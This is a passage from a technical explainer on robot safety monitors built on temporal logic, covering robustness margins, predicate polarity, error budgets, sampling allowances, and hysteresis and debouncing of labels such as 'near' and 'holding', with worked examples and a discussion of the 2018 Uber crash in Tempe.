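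Robustness is also useful while a robot is still working. *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2014) gives the example of a drone that must reach 600 feet within five minutes of a take-off command. With a minute left, a drone 10 feet short is in a much better position than one 100 feet short, although neither has reached the required height. A supervisor can compare the shortfall with how fast the drone can climb to decide whether to intervene.

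### What the number hides

Taking the minimum of several margins only makes sense if they are comparable. Suppose a robot carrying soup must stay more than 0.5 metres from people and keep the bowl within 15 degrees of upright. If the gap is 0.62 metres and the tilt is 10 degrees, the robot has 0.12 metres and 5 degrees to spare. Software that works in degrees reports a robustness of 0.12, from the gap, while software that works in radians reports 0.087, from the tilt. Both values are positive, so the verdict is the same, but the choice of units changes which condition appears closest to failing.

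Using the same unit throughout doesn't fully solve this. Suppose that under Rule B, a gripper counts as holding a 60 mm jar when the gap between its fingers is 55 to 65 mm. The gap reads 56 mm while the robot carries the jar, and the robot releases the jar 30 mm inside the bin's boundary. The rule's robustness is the smaller of the two margins, 1 mm. But if the finger reading is accurate to within 0.2 mm and the camera locates the bin only to within 20 mm, the grip margin is five times its error bound and the bin margin only 1.5 times. Dividing each margin by its error bound makes the margins comparable.

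Engineers also write predicates with formulas that aren't distances. For instance, code often compares squared distances to avoid calculating a square root. "Not near" then means that gap² − 0.25 is positive. At a gap of 0.62 metres, the value is about 0.134, which overstates the true margin of 0.12 metres. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) gives a theorem that if there is a limit on how fast each predicate's value can change as the state changes, the same kind of limit applies to the robustness of the whole rule. For gaps of up to 1 metre, the squared gap changes at most twice as fast as the gap, so dividing 0.134 by 2 gives a tolerance of 6.7 cm that the engineer can rely on.

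The minimum also depends only on the worst moment. A robot that comes within 0.52 metres of someone for an instant gets the same robustness as one that stays 0.52 metres away for an hour. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes a measure that uses averages instead. But a plain average would be a poor safety margin, because a long period far from someone could offset a moment with the blade dangerously close to them.

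### Building the margin into the rule

Robustness shows how much error a finished run could have absorbed, but a planner needs to provide for errors in advance. Fainekos, Girard and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal logic motion planning for dynamic robots*, give a method for this. A real robot has mass and can't change its velocity instantly. Planning is much easier for an imaginary robot that can, but the real robot then strays from the plan. The method alters the rule so that this straying can't cause a violation:

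1. **Bound the tracking error.** Design a controller that keeps the real robot within a distance δ of its planned position at every moment. For the robot and controller in the paper, the error is at most the distance the robot would cover in two seconds at the plan's top speed, provided its motors can accelerate hard enough. A top speed of 0.5 metres per second gives 1 metre.
2. **Push every "not" down to a predicate.** In Rule A, "not (holding and near)" becomes "not holding or not near", which means the same.
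3. **Treat "P" and "not P" as separate predicates.** "Not near" becomes a predicate of its own, true when the gap is more than 0.5 metres.
4. **Shrink all the truth sets by δ.** Keep a point only if everything within δ of it also lies in the set. Shrinking the truth set of "not near" enlarges that of "near", so this one operation shrinks the regions the robot must reach and enlarges those it must avoid.
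5. **Plan for the altered rule.** Divide the floor into cells in which the labels stay the same, combine the map of cells with the rule's automaton, and search for a path that satisfies the rule.

This is sound because, whenever the planned position is in a shrunken truth set, everything within δ of it lies in the original truth set. The real robot is within δ, so the original predicate is true for it at that moment. After step 2, "not" appears only in front of single predicates, and step 3 absorbs it into them. The remaining operators are ones such as "and", "or", "always" and "until", so making more predicates true cannot turn a true rule false. The real robot therefore satisfies the original rule whenever the plan satisfies the altered one.

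The guarantee depends on δ. If the wheels slip on a wet floor, the robot may stray farther than the controller's design allows, and the proof no longer applies.

In Fainekos and colleagues' main example, a robot must visit areas 2, 3 and 4 in order, then return to area 1 and stay there, avoiding areas 2 and 3 on the way back. Areas 2 and 3 therefore each have a shrunken version, which the robot must enter on the way out, and an enlarged version, which it must avoid on the way back.

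Maity and Baras (2018), in *Event-Triggered Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Constraints*, apply the same method to a different source of error. Their controller reduces sensing and communication by updating its commands only when necessary, so the path differs slightly from the one that continuous updates would produce. They bound this difference, adjust the rule to account for it, and show that the method also tolerates a limited delay in transmitting measurements.

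### One word, two predicates

The polarity of a predicate in a rule is positive if the rule needs the predicate to be true, and negative if the rule needs it to be false. Suppose a robot has to be near someone before it hands them a cup, and near again means a gap of at most 0.5 metres. With a margin of 0.1 metres, the thresholds are:

| Rule | Polarity of "near" | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Never hold a knife near a person | Negative | 0.6 m |
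| Do not let go of the cup until it is near the person | Positive | 0.4 m |

A word like "near" needs two predicates in software, such as "possibly near" and "certainly near". If "near" means within 0.5 metres and measurements can be off by 0.1 metres, a measured gap between 0.4 and 0.6 metres is neither certainly near nor certainly not near. At a measured gap of 0.55 metres, for example, the true gap could be anything from 0.45 to 0.65 metres. The robot should not hold a knife there, because the true gap might count as near, and it should not let go of the cup, because the gap might not. Hysteresis also uses two thresholds, but it keeps the previous label between them to prevent flicker.

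Polarity is easy to misjudge in rules with "if". "If the person is near, move slowly" means the same as "the person is not near, or the robot is moving slowly". "Near" is negative in this rule and "slowly" is positive, so "near" needs the larger threshold of 0.6 metres. If "slowly" means at most 0.25 metres per second and the speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.02, the limit for "slowly" falls to 0.23.

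Some rules require one thing when a predicate is true and the opposite when it is false. Suppose a warning light must be on exactly when a person is near. When the person is in the band, the altered rule requires the light to be on, because the person might be near, and off, because the person might not be. No robot can satisfy this, so anyone who walks up to it will cause a violation. The engineer has to change the rule, for example by allowing the light to be on or off in the band.

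The safety margin for "holding" also goes on opposite sides in the two example rules. Rule A forbids the robot from holding the knife when a person is near, so "holding" should include doubtful cases. Rule B requires the robot to keep holding the jar until it is inside the bin, so "holding" should exclude them. If the finger reading can be wrong by 0.2 mm, the range that counts as holding the knife should widen from 15–25 mm to 14.8–25.2 mm under Rule A, and the range for the jar should shrink from 55–65 mm to 55.2–64.8 mm under Rule B.

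This doesn't work directly for a test such as "two fingers touch the object", which has no distance to adjust. The engineer has to change the condition instead, perhaps by requiring one finger for Rule A and two for Rule B.

Under Rule B, the region that counts as "inside" must shrink to allow for measurement error. Enlarging every region that a safety rule mentions is a common instinct, but here it would make the robot more dangerous. Suppose a bin is 30 cm wide, so a jar's centre is inside when it is within 15 cm of the middle, and the measured position can be wrong by 2 cm. The safe version of "inside" requires a measured distance of at most 13 cm. If the engineer enlarges the region to 17 cm instead, the robot may let go when the jar's centre is up to 4 cm outside the bin.

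The SafeManip benchmark applies the same logic to its microwave, using a strict test for "inside" when releasing food and a loose one when checking that the microwave is empty.

Shrinking can go wrong if the container's region is made of several pieces. Suppose an annotator has marked the space inside a bin as two boxes that meet in the middle. Shrinking each box by 2 cm leaves a strip 4 cm wide in the centre of the bin where nothing counts as inside. Software should merge the boxes into one region before shrinking it.

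### What can happen between readings?

A monitor reads the gap at intervals, but a person can get hurt between readings. Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, work out when readings are enough to judge what happened in between. They assume a limit on how much the measured quantity can change in a given time. If the gap changes by at most v metres per second and the readings are T seconds apart, it can shrink by at most

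> v × T

before the next reading. At a closing speed of 1 metre per second and 20 readings per second, this is 5 cm. With a fast robot moving at 1 metre per second towards a person walking at 1.6, it is 13 cm. Fainekos and Pappas prove that if the robustness calculated from the readings is greater than this allowance, the rule also holds at all the moments in between.

When checking a recording, software knows the readings on both sides of each interval and can use a smaller allowance. Every moment between two readings is at most T/2 from one of them. The gap can therefore fall at most v × T/2 below the lower reading, or 2.5 cm in the 1 metre per second example. More precisely, if the two readings are g₁ and g₂, the smallest possible gap between them is

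> (g₁ + g₂ − v × T) / 2

For readings of 0.60 and 0.58 metres, the formula gives 0.565 metres. It also assumes that the gap can't widen faster than v. Otherwise, the knife could move towards the person within the speed limit and then jump back before the next reading. A live monitor doesn't yet have the next reading, so it needs the full 5 cm margin.

If the robustness is smaller than the allowance, the robot may have kept the rule, but the readings don't prove it. Fainekos and Pappas suggest taking readings more often, either throughout or only when the robustness is low. At 100 readings per second, the 5 cm allowance falls to 1 cm. They also propose a separate limit for each interval, which would help when the time between readings varies.

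Rules with time limits also need a margin in time. Suppose readings are 0.05 seconds apart. If a jar must be in the bin at some point between 1 and 2 seconds from now, the software should look for a reading that shows it there between 1.05 and 1.95 seconds. If the jar must stay in the bin throughout that second, the software should check from 0.95 to 2.05 seconds. Readings must also be frequent enough to fall within each time window. With no readings between 1 and 2 seconds, "always inside" would count as true because no reading showed the jar outside. Keeping the interval between readings below a third of the rule's shortest time window avoids this.

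### An error budget

Sensors and controllers add errors of their own. The camera's estimate of the person's position may be wrong, and the arm may not hold the knife exactly at its position in the robot's model. If each error has a known limit, the engineer can add the limits together, after converting any error in the knife's angle to a distance. If the angle at the wrist is wrong by 2 degrees, the tip of a knife that extends 20 cm from the wrist is wrong by about 0.7 cm.

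The 0.1 metre margin used for "near" could come from the following illustrative budget:

| Source of error | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Change in the gap before the next reading, at 1 m/s and 20 readings per second | 5.0 cm |
| Position of the person's surface | 3.0 cm |
| Position of the gripper | 1.0 cm |
| Angle of the knife, at its tip | 0.7 cm |
| Total | 9.7 cm |

In one of their examples, Fainekos and Pappas add noise of up to 0.1 to a signal but allow a margin of 0.2, because they are comparing two noisy values and the noise can push them in opposite directions. Rule A is about the true gap, so the engineer needs to count the error in the latest reading only once.

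An engineer also has to avoid counting an error twice. If the threshold for "near" is the protective separation distance, it already allows for position errors and for the movement of both robot and person during the reaction time. Adding the whole error budget again would make the "near" region larger than necessary.

Adding worst cases assumes that every error reaches its limit at once and in the same direction, which rarely happens. If the three position and angle errors are independent, an engineer could combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 3.2 cm instead of 4.7 cm. This estimate is more realistic, but the theorems no longer guarantee the result.

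A safety margin can't compensate for errors that have no limit. If the camera fails to detect a person, raising the threshold for "near" from 0.5 metres to 0.6 or even 5 metres makes no difference.

### When the margins leave no room

Suppose a robot has to carry a knife between two seated people who are 1.2 metres apart. If the knife takes up 5 cm of the width, a threshold of 0.5 metres on each side requires a gap of 1.05 metres, so the robot can pass. With a threshold of 0.6 metres, it needs 1.25 metres and cannot pass. If it must reach the other side and has no other route, no plan satisfies the 0.6-metre rule.

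Too large a margin can eliminate a region that the robot must reach. Maity and Baras point out that this happens once the margin exceeds the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the region. For example, a cutlery tray compartment that is 8 cm wide disappears at any margin above 4 cm, so under Rule B the robot could never put a fork down.

Margins also add up when several robots share a space. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-agent Motion Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, plan for robots that can each stray from their paths by up to a known distance. Their method shrinks or enlarges the regions in the rule by that distance and adds it to each robot's radius. If two robots each have a radius of 0.3 metres and an error of up to 0.1 metres, their planned centres must stay more than 0.8 metres apart, instead of 0.6.

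If the search in Fainekos and colleagues' method finds no path, their planner has no plan with that margin on its map, but the original task may still be possible. Slowing down is often the simplest remedy, because their tracking error is proportional to the top speed. In the example with the two seated people, slowing from 1 metre per second to 0.25 would reduce the allowance between readings from 5 cm to 1.25 cm. The total margin would then be about 6 cm and the robot would need 1.17 metres, so it could pass as long as neither person moved.

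Another remedy is to calculate the error separately for each manoeuvre instead of using one worst-case bound for everything the robot might do. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (*Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, 2020) note that a single bound has to cover even erratic plans the robot would never choose, and that the lost free space can leave it stuck. Their method restricts the robot to a family of smooth manoeuvres. Before the robot sets off, software calculates the region the robot could occupy during each manoeuvre, including its tracking error. While driving, the robot rules out manoeuvres whose region touches an obstacle, and every plan includes a safe way to stop.

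They tested this on a Segway at up to 1.25 metres per second and a small car-like robot at 1.5 metres per second, among randomly placed boxes. The method was safe in dozens of physical demonstrations and thousands of simulations. But the guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, so it would need an extra allowance for people.

A more recent approach is to search for the plan with the largest margin instead of fixing the margin in advance. *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (Pries, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a timed automaton, which moves to a new internal state when certain predicates are true and its clocks are within certain limits. In the "robustified" version, the predicates must be true with a margin to spare, or the clocks must be within their limits with time to spare. The planner makes one of these margins as large as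 it can while keeping the path smooth and short.

The kind of margin affects what the robot does. In one test, a robot could visit any of three regions, each within its own time window. The shortest path led to one region, and the plan with the most space to spare led to the largest region. The plan with the most time to spare led to the region with the longest time window, although it was the farthest away.

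In five benchmark scenarios, the planner found plans with spatial margins of 0.20 to 0.70 in under eight seconds each. An earlier planner that could not maximise margins left margins of 0 to 0.13, so some of its plans ran along a boundary. A slower, simplified method designed to find the best possible plan reached the same spatial margins as the new planner in the three scenarios it could solve within 20 minutes. The new planner is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and in one scenario its plan included an unnecessary loop.

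Maximising a margin shows how much room the robot can have, but the engineer still has to compare that with how much it needs. If the largest possible margin around a person is 5 cm and the error budget is 9.7 cm, the plan isn't safe. The smallest margin along the route also limits the overall margin, so if the robot has to pass through a doorway with 5 cm to spare, keeping the knife more than 5 cm beyond the threshold for "near" later on doesn't increase the overall margin. For Rule A, it would be safer to require the full 0.1 metres around people and let the planner maximise only the other margins.

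## How is a label kept from flickering at the boundary?

Engineers mainly use hysteresis or debouncing to keep a label from flickering. Hysteresis uses one threshold to switch the label on and another to switch it off. Debouncing changes the label only after the new value has lasted for a set number of readings. Both methods make the label depend on past readings as well as the current one, and both can delay a warning if engineers apply them to the change that triggers it.

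### What one false reading can do

Once the monitor for Rule A enters its "violated" state, it stays there, so a single false reading can decide the verdict on a whole run. Suppose a robot holds a knife with nobody nearby, and the software wrongly detects a person in one frame in 100,000 on average. At 20 frames per second, an hour contains 72,000 frames, so the monitor would report a false violation in about half of hour-long runs.

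Under Rule B, a false reading can hide a real violation. If "inside" is wrongly true for a single frame while the robot is still carrying the jar across the kitchen, the monitor moves permanently to "done" and will not report a violation if the robot drops the jar a second later.

In the SafeManip benchmark, Huang and colleagues pair each rule with a recovery condition so that the monitor doesn't stay in the violated state permanently. After a violation, the monitor waits until the condition is met, then resets and starts checking again. This lets them count repeated violations, but it also means flicker can inflate the count. A label that flickers ten times could count as ten violations, where an ordinary monitor would record one.

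False values are only one kind of disturbance. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) defines four disturbances to a monitor's input. It notes that messages from a Mars rover sometimes arrive out of order, and that missing drone data can cause false readings, which force engineers to adjust monitors by hand. The table applies the four disturbances to the two example rules.

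| Disturbance | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| A label set repeats | No effect | No effect |
| Two neighbouring label sets swap places | No effect | Can create or hide a violation |
| A label set goes missing | Can hide a violation | Can create or hide a violation |
| A wrong label set replaces the right one | Can create or hide a violation | Can create or hide a violation |

Rule A only forbids a certain label set from ever occurring, so order doesn't affect it. Rule B is entirely about order. Flicker belongs in the last row, where neither rule is safe.

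Repeating a label over several readings can affect whether a rule containing "next" is satisfied. *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations* (Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that, applied to the knife, means "whenever the knife is near the person, it is not near at the next step". If software reads the labels 20 times a second, the knife has 0.05 seconds to move away, and at 100 readings a second it has 0.01 seconds. If a new step begins only when the label changes, the knife can stay near for an hour and still satisfy the rule, because the next change has to be to "not near". A label that flickered at every reading would also satisfy the rule, even if the knife never moved.

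Flicker in a shield can make the robot move back and forth. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) discusses safety filters that let the robot's normal controller run until it is about to do something unsafe, then switch to a backup. In principle this interferes as little as possible, but the robot can move erratically if the normal controller keeps driving it towards the boundary. Suppose the shield pulls a knife back whenever the near label is true. Once the label turns false, the normal controller pushes the knife forward again, and the cycle repeats.

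This cycle happens even with perfect sensors. Using two thresholds slows it but doesn't end it, because the knife then moves back and forth between them. Another kind of filter avoids the switch by calculating, at each moment, the safe command closest to the one the normal controller chose. The correction then grows smoothly as the robot approaches the boundary.

### Infinitely many switches

Reading the sensors more often doesn't stop a label from flickering. Kordabad and colleagues show this with Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random jitter. In their example, a point starts at −1.5 and moves randomly, and a predicate is true when the point is at zero or above. In any interval that begins when the point first reaches zero, however short, the point takes both positive and negative values, so a label that depends only on its current position switches infinitely often.

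There is then no first change after that moment, so there is no next label. The sequence of labels that linear temporal logic (LTL) needs is undefined, so the rule is neither true nor false.

Software that takes 20 readings a second can record at most 20 label changes a second, so no real monitor records infinitely many. But engineers use random models of this kind to prove that robots stay safe despite disturbances, and such a proof requires that a sequence of labels exist.

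The remedy is to give each predicate an on-set and an off-set, two regions that include their edges and have no point in common. The label becomes true when the state reaches the on-set and false when it reaches the off-set. Anywhere else, it keeps its old value. Kordabad and colleagues prove that the label then switches only finitely many times in any bounded period, as long as the state changes continuously. The argument has four steps:

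1. Over a bounded period, a continuous path stays within a bounded region. The parts of the on-set and off-set that it visits are therefore some positive distance apart.
2. Because the path is continuous, there is some minimum time, t_min, that it needs to cross that distance.
3. The switches of one predicate alternate between the two sets, so they are at least t_min apart. In a period of length t, the predicate can switch at most 1 + t/t_min times.
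4. There are finitely many predicates, so the total number of switches is finite too.

In one simulated example, the label switches on at 1 and off at −1. It changes only twice, while a label with a single boundary at zero changes many times.

The number of switches can be finite and still large. If t_min is 0.1 seconds, the formula allows 101 switches in 10 seconds. The theorem guarantees that the rule has a meaning, but the engineer still has to make the band wide enough to keep the label steady.

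### Late, or never

Kordabad and colleagues also give a standard way to construct the two sets, in which the engineer picks a distance ρ. The label switches on once the state is at least ρ inside the truth set, and off once it is at least ρ outside. In the band between, the label keeps its previous value. They note that this band "is part of the specification", so changing ρ changes the rule.

This recipe is dangerous for Rule A because it switches the label on late. Suppose near means a gap of at most 0.5 metres and ρ is 5 cm. The label switches on at 0.45 metres, so the warning comes 5 cm late. If the person stops 0.46 metres from the blade, the warning never comes, and the robot could hold the knife there indefinitely without the monitor reporting a violation.

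The solution is to enlarge the truth set by ρ before applying the recipe, just as engineers add a safety margin for measurement errors.

| Version of near | Switches on at | Switches off at |
|---|---|---|
| Standard band around 0.5 m | 0.45 m | 0.55 m |
| Truth set enlarged by 5 cm first | 0.50 m | 0.60 m |

With the enlarged set, the label switches on exactly where the original definition requires, but the robot has to move the knife 10 cm further away before the label switches off.

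The standard band is already cautious for the predicate *inside* in Rule B. With a ρ of 2 cm, the jar has to be 2 cm inside the region's edge before the robot may release it.

### A noisy gap at 20 readings a second

To see how much each method helps, suppose a monitor reads the gap between a knife and a person 20 times a second, and "near" means a gap of at most 10 cm. The true gap is exactly 10 cm. The errors in the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm.

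With a single threshold at 10 cm, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side. Consecutive readings therefore fall on opposite sides half the time, and the label flips about 10 times a second.

A symmetric five-frame debounce changes the label only after five consecutive readings with the opposite value. If each reading at the boundary is like a fair coin toss, the label still flips about every 62 frames, or 3.1 seconds, on average.

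With hysteresis, the label switches on at 10 cm and off at 14 cm. If the true distance stays at 10 cm, a reading has to be 4 cm too high, or four standard deviations, to switch the label off. The chance of that is about 1 in 31,600 per reading, so it happens about once every 26 minutes. The label then usually comes back on within a few frames.

That comparison favors hysteresis because a gap of 10 cm is at the edge of the band. In the middle, at 12 cm, a 2 cm error in either direction can flip the label. Each reading has about a 1 in 44 chance of flipping it, so the label flips every 2.2 seconds on average, more often than the debounced label ever does. The table therefore also gives the result at the worst gap for each method.

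| Method | Average time before the label switches off, at 10 cm | Average time between flips, at the worst gap | Longest delay after a real crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 10 cm | 0.1 s | 0.1 s, at 10 cm | 0.05 s |
| One threshold, five-frame debounce | 3.1 s | 3.1 s, at 10 cm | 0.25 s |
| On at 10 cm, off at 14 cm | 26 min | 2.2 s, at 12 cm | 0.05 s |
| On at 10 cm, off after five frames at 14 cm or more | Practically never | About 90 s, at 13.3 cm | 0.05 s |

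The last column is measured without noise, starting when the gap falls to 10 cm. The method in the last row combines hysteresis with a debounce that applies only when the label switches off. It works best by a wide margin and warns as quickly as a single threshold.

Widening the band also helps. If the label switches off at 18 cm instead of 14 cm, it flips most often at a gap of 14 cm, and even then only about once every 26 minutes. But the robot then has to move the knife 8 cm farther away before it can continue, which may be impractical at a crowded table.

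The coin-tossing calculation is valid only if the errors are independent. Camera errors often persist for several frames, for instance while a sleeve hides someone's hand. Five wrong readings in a row are then much more likely than calculated, so debouncing helps less. Persistent errors weaken hysteresis less, because it depends mainly on how large the errors are.

### What a delay costs

A five-frame debounce at 20 frames per second can delay a label by 0.25 seconds. If the gap between the blade and a person is closing at 0.5 metres per second, it shrinks by 12.5 cm in that time. With a 10 cm threshold, the blade would touch the person 0.2 seconds after crossing it, and the label would change at that moment or later.

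An engineer can compensate for the delay by raising the threshold, but the increase has to be larger at higher speeds. For the fast robot with a protective separation distance of 1.05 metres, waiting for four extra readings adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time. The robot and the person approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so the distance has to grow by 0.52 metres, to 1.57 metres.

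Smoothing the measurements before comparing them with a threshold causes a similar delay. Averaging the last five readings reduces the 1 cm noise to about 0.45 cm, but during a steady approach the average is two frames behind, so at 0.5 metres per second it overstates the gap by 5 cm.

*The Space-Time Transform* (2026) shows in simulations that the type of smoothing can affect safety. One version of its method reduced chatter in the control commands by more than 99 per cent, and every run stayed safe. Another version used a filter that responded more slowly at first, so braking built up too late and the system crossed the safety boundary in 8 per cent of runs.

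A deliberate delay also played a part in a fatal crash in 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In slides on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, Poland (2022) notes that the software's label for the hazard changed from an unknown object to a vehicle and then to a bicycle. The software relied more on this label than on the object's previous positions to predict its path, so a change of label could change the predicted path.

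According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. It held back any planned braking for one second while the car alerted its human driver. Poland gives the car's speed 1.2 seconds before impact as 43.2 miles per hour, or about 19 metres per second. The car could still have braked to reduce the force of the collision, but it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

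Uber's engineers needed to keep the car from braking hard for every false alarm, which is also dangerous. But they applied the delay to the label that signals danger, and the car's threshold for reacting did not include enough margin to cover that delay.

### The smoothing devices in SafeManip

Huang and colleagues use six devices to turn raw readings into steady labels and events. Each frame lasts 50 milliseconds.

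| Device | Window | What it does | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric debounce | 5 frames | Changes a label in either direction only after the new value has lasted for the whole window | Stops brief false contacts and dropouts from changing which object counts as grasped, or what counts as being in the microwave |
| Sticky-true debounce | 5 frames | Switches to true at once, but to false only after the whole window | Keeps an object that has settled from missing its deadline |
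| Age counter | 20 frames | Reports a contact only if it lasts longer than the window | Tolerates brief grazes |
| Timeout counter | 100 frames | Sets a deadline for events such as settling | Allows a verdict before the recording ends |
| Edge | 1 frame | Marks the moment when a label changes | Turns a lasting condition, such as holding, into an event, such as the end of a grasp |
| Latch | No fixed limit | Keeps the target of an action until the robot completes, abandons or changes it | Counts one approach as one event |

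Strictly speaking, only the debounces suppress flicker. The age counter makes the rule more lenient, because the monitor is designed to ignore a 20-frame contact even though the contact is real. This may be reasonable when a pan brushes against a cupboard, but a blade can do serious damage in one second.

Without a timeout, a rule such as "the cup eventually settles" can fail only when the recording ends, because until then the cup might still settle. A deadline of 100 frames lets the monitor report the violation after five seconds and then check whether the robot recovers.

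The sticky-true debounce is the most questionable choice. A cup rocking from side to side is almost still for an instant at the end of each swing. The software would label it stable at once and keep that label until the cup had moved for five frames. If the cup were also supported and clear of the gripper, it could count as settled in that instant, even if it then fell over. Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising objects that had settled just before the deadline, but they could instead have debounced the label in both directions and extended the deadline by five frames.

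The rule about keeping a steady grip uses the raw grasp label, which has no debounce, so the duty to keep the object steady ends when the object leaves the fingers, not five frames later.

Checking a second measurement can also remove a false alarm without the long wait that a debounce needs. For example, testing whether the boxes around the gripper and the object have separated removes false alarms caused by brief losses of contact.

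### Fast into danger, slow out of it

These examples show that a label should switch quickly to the value that could lead to a violation and slowly to the value that lets the robot continue.

For Rule A, near and holding should therefore become true at once and false only after a delay. As with safety margins, Rule B needs the reverse for holding, which should become false at once, so one debounced version of holding can't serve both rules well. Rule B also needs inside to become true only after the jar has been in the bin for several frames.

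Designers of backup controllers for aircraft and robots use this asymmetry. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes between unlatched and latched systems. An unlatched system returns control to the normal controller as soon as the warning condition clears. A latched system keeps the backup in charge until it meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a human operator's approval. Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

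Engineers can base the release condition on distance or time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) in effect uses distance, since the backup keeps control until the system is well inside the safe region. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the backup keeps control for a minimum period so that the robot can stabilise.

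A minimum time between switches is risky if it applies in both directions. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) compares a supervisor that can switch only after a minimum time with one that can switch as soon as a measurement leaves its band. If the knife robot used the first kind and had just returned to normal control, and a person then stepped forward, it could not switch to backup control until the minimum time had passed. The minimum should apply only to the return from backup to normal control.

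The design rule conflicts with avoiding nuisance stops. If near becomes true after a single reading, every false reading stops the robot, and a slow return to false makes each stop longer. Suppose one frame in 1,000 falsely shows a person close by. At 20 frames per second, this happens about every 50 seconds. If each false alarm stops the robot for two seconds, the robot stands still about 4 per cent of the time, and its owner may well turn the monitor off.

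Requiring two false readings in a row would reduce the rate to about one stop in 14 hours, if the errors are independent. The extra frame delays a real alarm by 0.05 seconds, so the fast robot's threshold would have to grow by 13 cm. This is worth doing for many robots, provided the engineer also increases the threshold.

The trade-off is worse for labels that come from a camera, because their errors tend to persist. *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) tested such labels on videos of people handling objects, after adding problems such as blur, hidden hands and missing frames. Labels for simple spatial relations held up fairly well, but those for contact, grasp and release were more fragile. False detections, hidden objects and missing frames did the most damage when severe.

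These results suggest that the "holding" label will flicker more than the "near" label on a real robot, and that two or three extra frames won't fix it. In a separate test with moderate problems, software identified the action correctly 74 per cent of the time when it used each label's confidence score, and 64 per cent when it didn't. A label with low confidence could count as "unknown", which Rule A should treat as dangerous.

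### A label with a memory

The labelling function L takes only the current physical state, so it can't represent hysteresis. Thiele, Fey and colleagues (2020), in *System identification of a hysteresis-controlled pump system using SINDy*, give a formula for a two-threshold switch, based on one that the physicist Ferenc Preisach introduced in 1935 to model magnetism. For the enlarged version of near, it becomes:

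> near = true, if gap ≤ 0.50 m
> near = false, if gap ≥ 0.60 m
> near = its previous value, if the gap is in between

At the same gap of 0.55 metres, near is true if the person has just stepped back from the knife and false if they are approaching from across the room. Rule A therefore forbids the robot from holding a knife in the first case and allows it in the second.

A shield therefore has to include the stored label in its model. If h is the current set of labels, x the new physical state and q the state of the rule's automaton, each step has two updates:

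> new h = Γ(h, x)
> new q = δ(q, new h)

Here Γ applies the switching thresholds, and δ is the automaton's lookup table. Kordabad and colleagues prove that a model that stores the physical state and the label together at each switch satisfies exactly the same LTL rules as the original continuous motion. A shield whose model leaves out h would treat the two scenes at 0.55 metres as the same, and could permit an action that the monitor then reports as a violation.

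Debouncing needs more memory than hysteresis because the software also has to store how long the new value has lasted. A predicate with hysteresis has two possible stored states, true and false. A symmetric five-frame debounce has ten, because each label can be paired with a count from 0 to 4. Two predicates therefore have 100 combined states with debouncing, compared with 4 with hysteresis, and a shield that computes safe actions in advance has to consider every combination that can occur.

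The extra memory needn't invalidate a proof. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023), a robot switches between a learned controller and one that reduces risk. Originally, it could switch back to the learned controller only when the condition "Risk OK" held. To prevent chattering, the paper also requires the risk to have been OK for T seconds, and adds a component to the state to record this. The proof that the robot reaches its goal still holds, because the change only moves some states from the learned controller to the risk-reducing one.

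Memory can also introduce flicker. Zhang and Shell (2024), in *An abstract theory of sensor eventification*, study sensors that report only changes. Their example is a drone that can fly or drive around a home and chooses between the two based on changes in the light. One version of its software uses very little memory, but it alternates between two internal states when it receives a series of "no change" reports, so the drone would take off, land and take off again while the light stayed the same.

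They call software output-stable if a "no change" report never alters its output. They prove that a stable version exists, and show how to construct it, whenever successive changes can be added together into one total change and the right output depends only on the first reading and that total.

This eliminates flicker that the software creates, but not flicker from sensor noise. If a sensor wrongly reports "closer, farther, closer", the software treats those readings as real changes, so the label still needs hysteresis or a delay. The theory also assumes that time advances in steps, as it does in most robot software.

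Any label with a memory needs a starting value. Kordabad and colleagues mention the simple choice of starting a predicate as true only if the state is already in its on-set. With the standard band for near, a robot that restarts while holding a knife 0.48 metres from someone would start with near false and keep it false until the gap shrank to 0.45 metres. Their theorem also allows the label to start as true anywhere in the band, which is the better choice for Rule A. The same applies when the camera loses sight of a person and finds them again, if the software treats them as someone new.

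## Can learned models and language models draw the boundary instead?

Trained models can judge whether a predicate is true, fit its threshold, write the rule that contains it, or choose which predicate suits a scene. These methods still depend on a cutoff distance for "near", which can come from the people who labelled the training data, recorded demonstrations, a default setting or a language model's guess. That distance is often harder to find than a number in a formula.

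### Classifiers and a running belief

Suppose a robot lowers a mug until it feels a force above 2 newtons, then opens its gripper. If a knock produces that force while the mug is in mid-air, the robot drops it. Migimatsu, Lian and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic State Estimation with Predicates for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, use this example to show why hand-tuned thresholds are brittle. For each predicate, they instead train a classifier that takes sensor readings and returns a score between 0 and 1.

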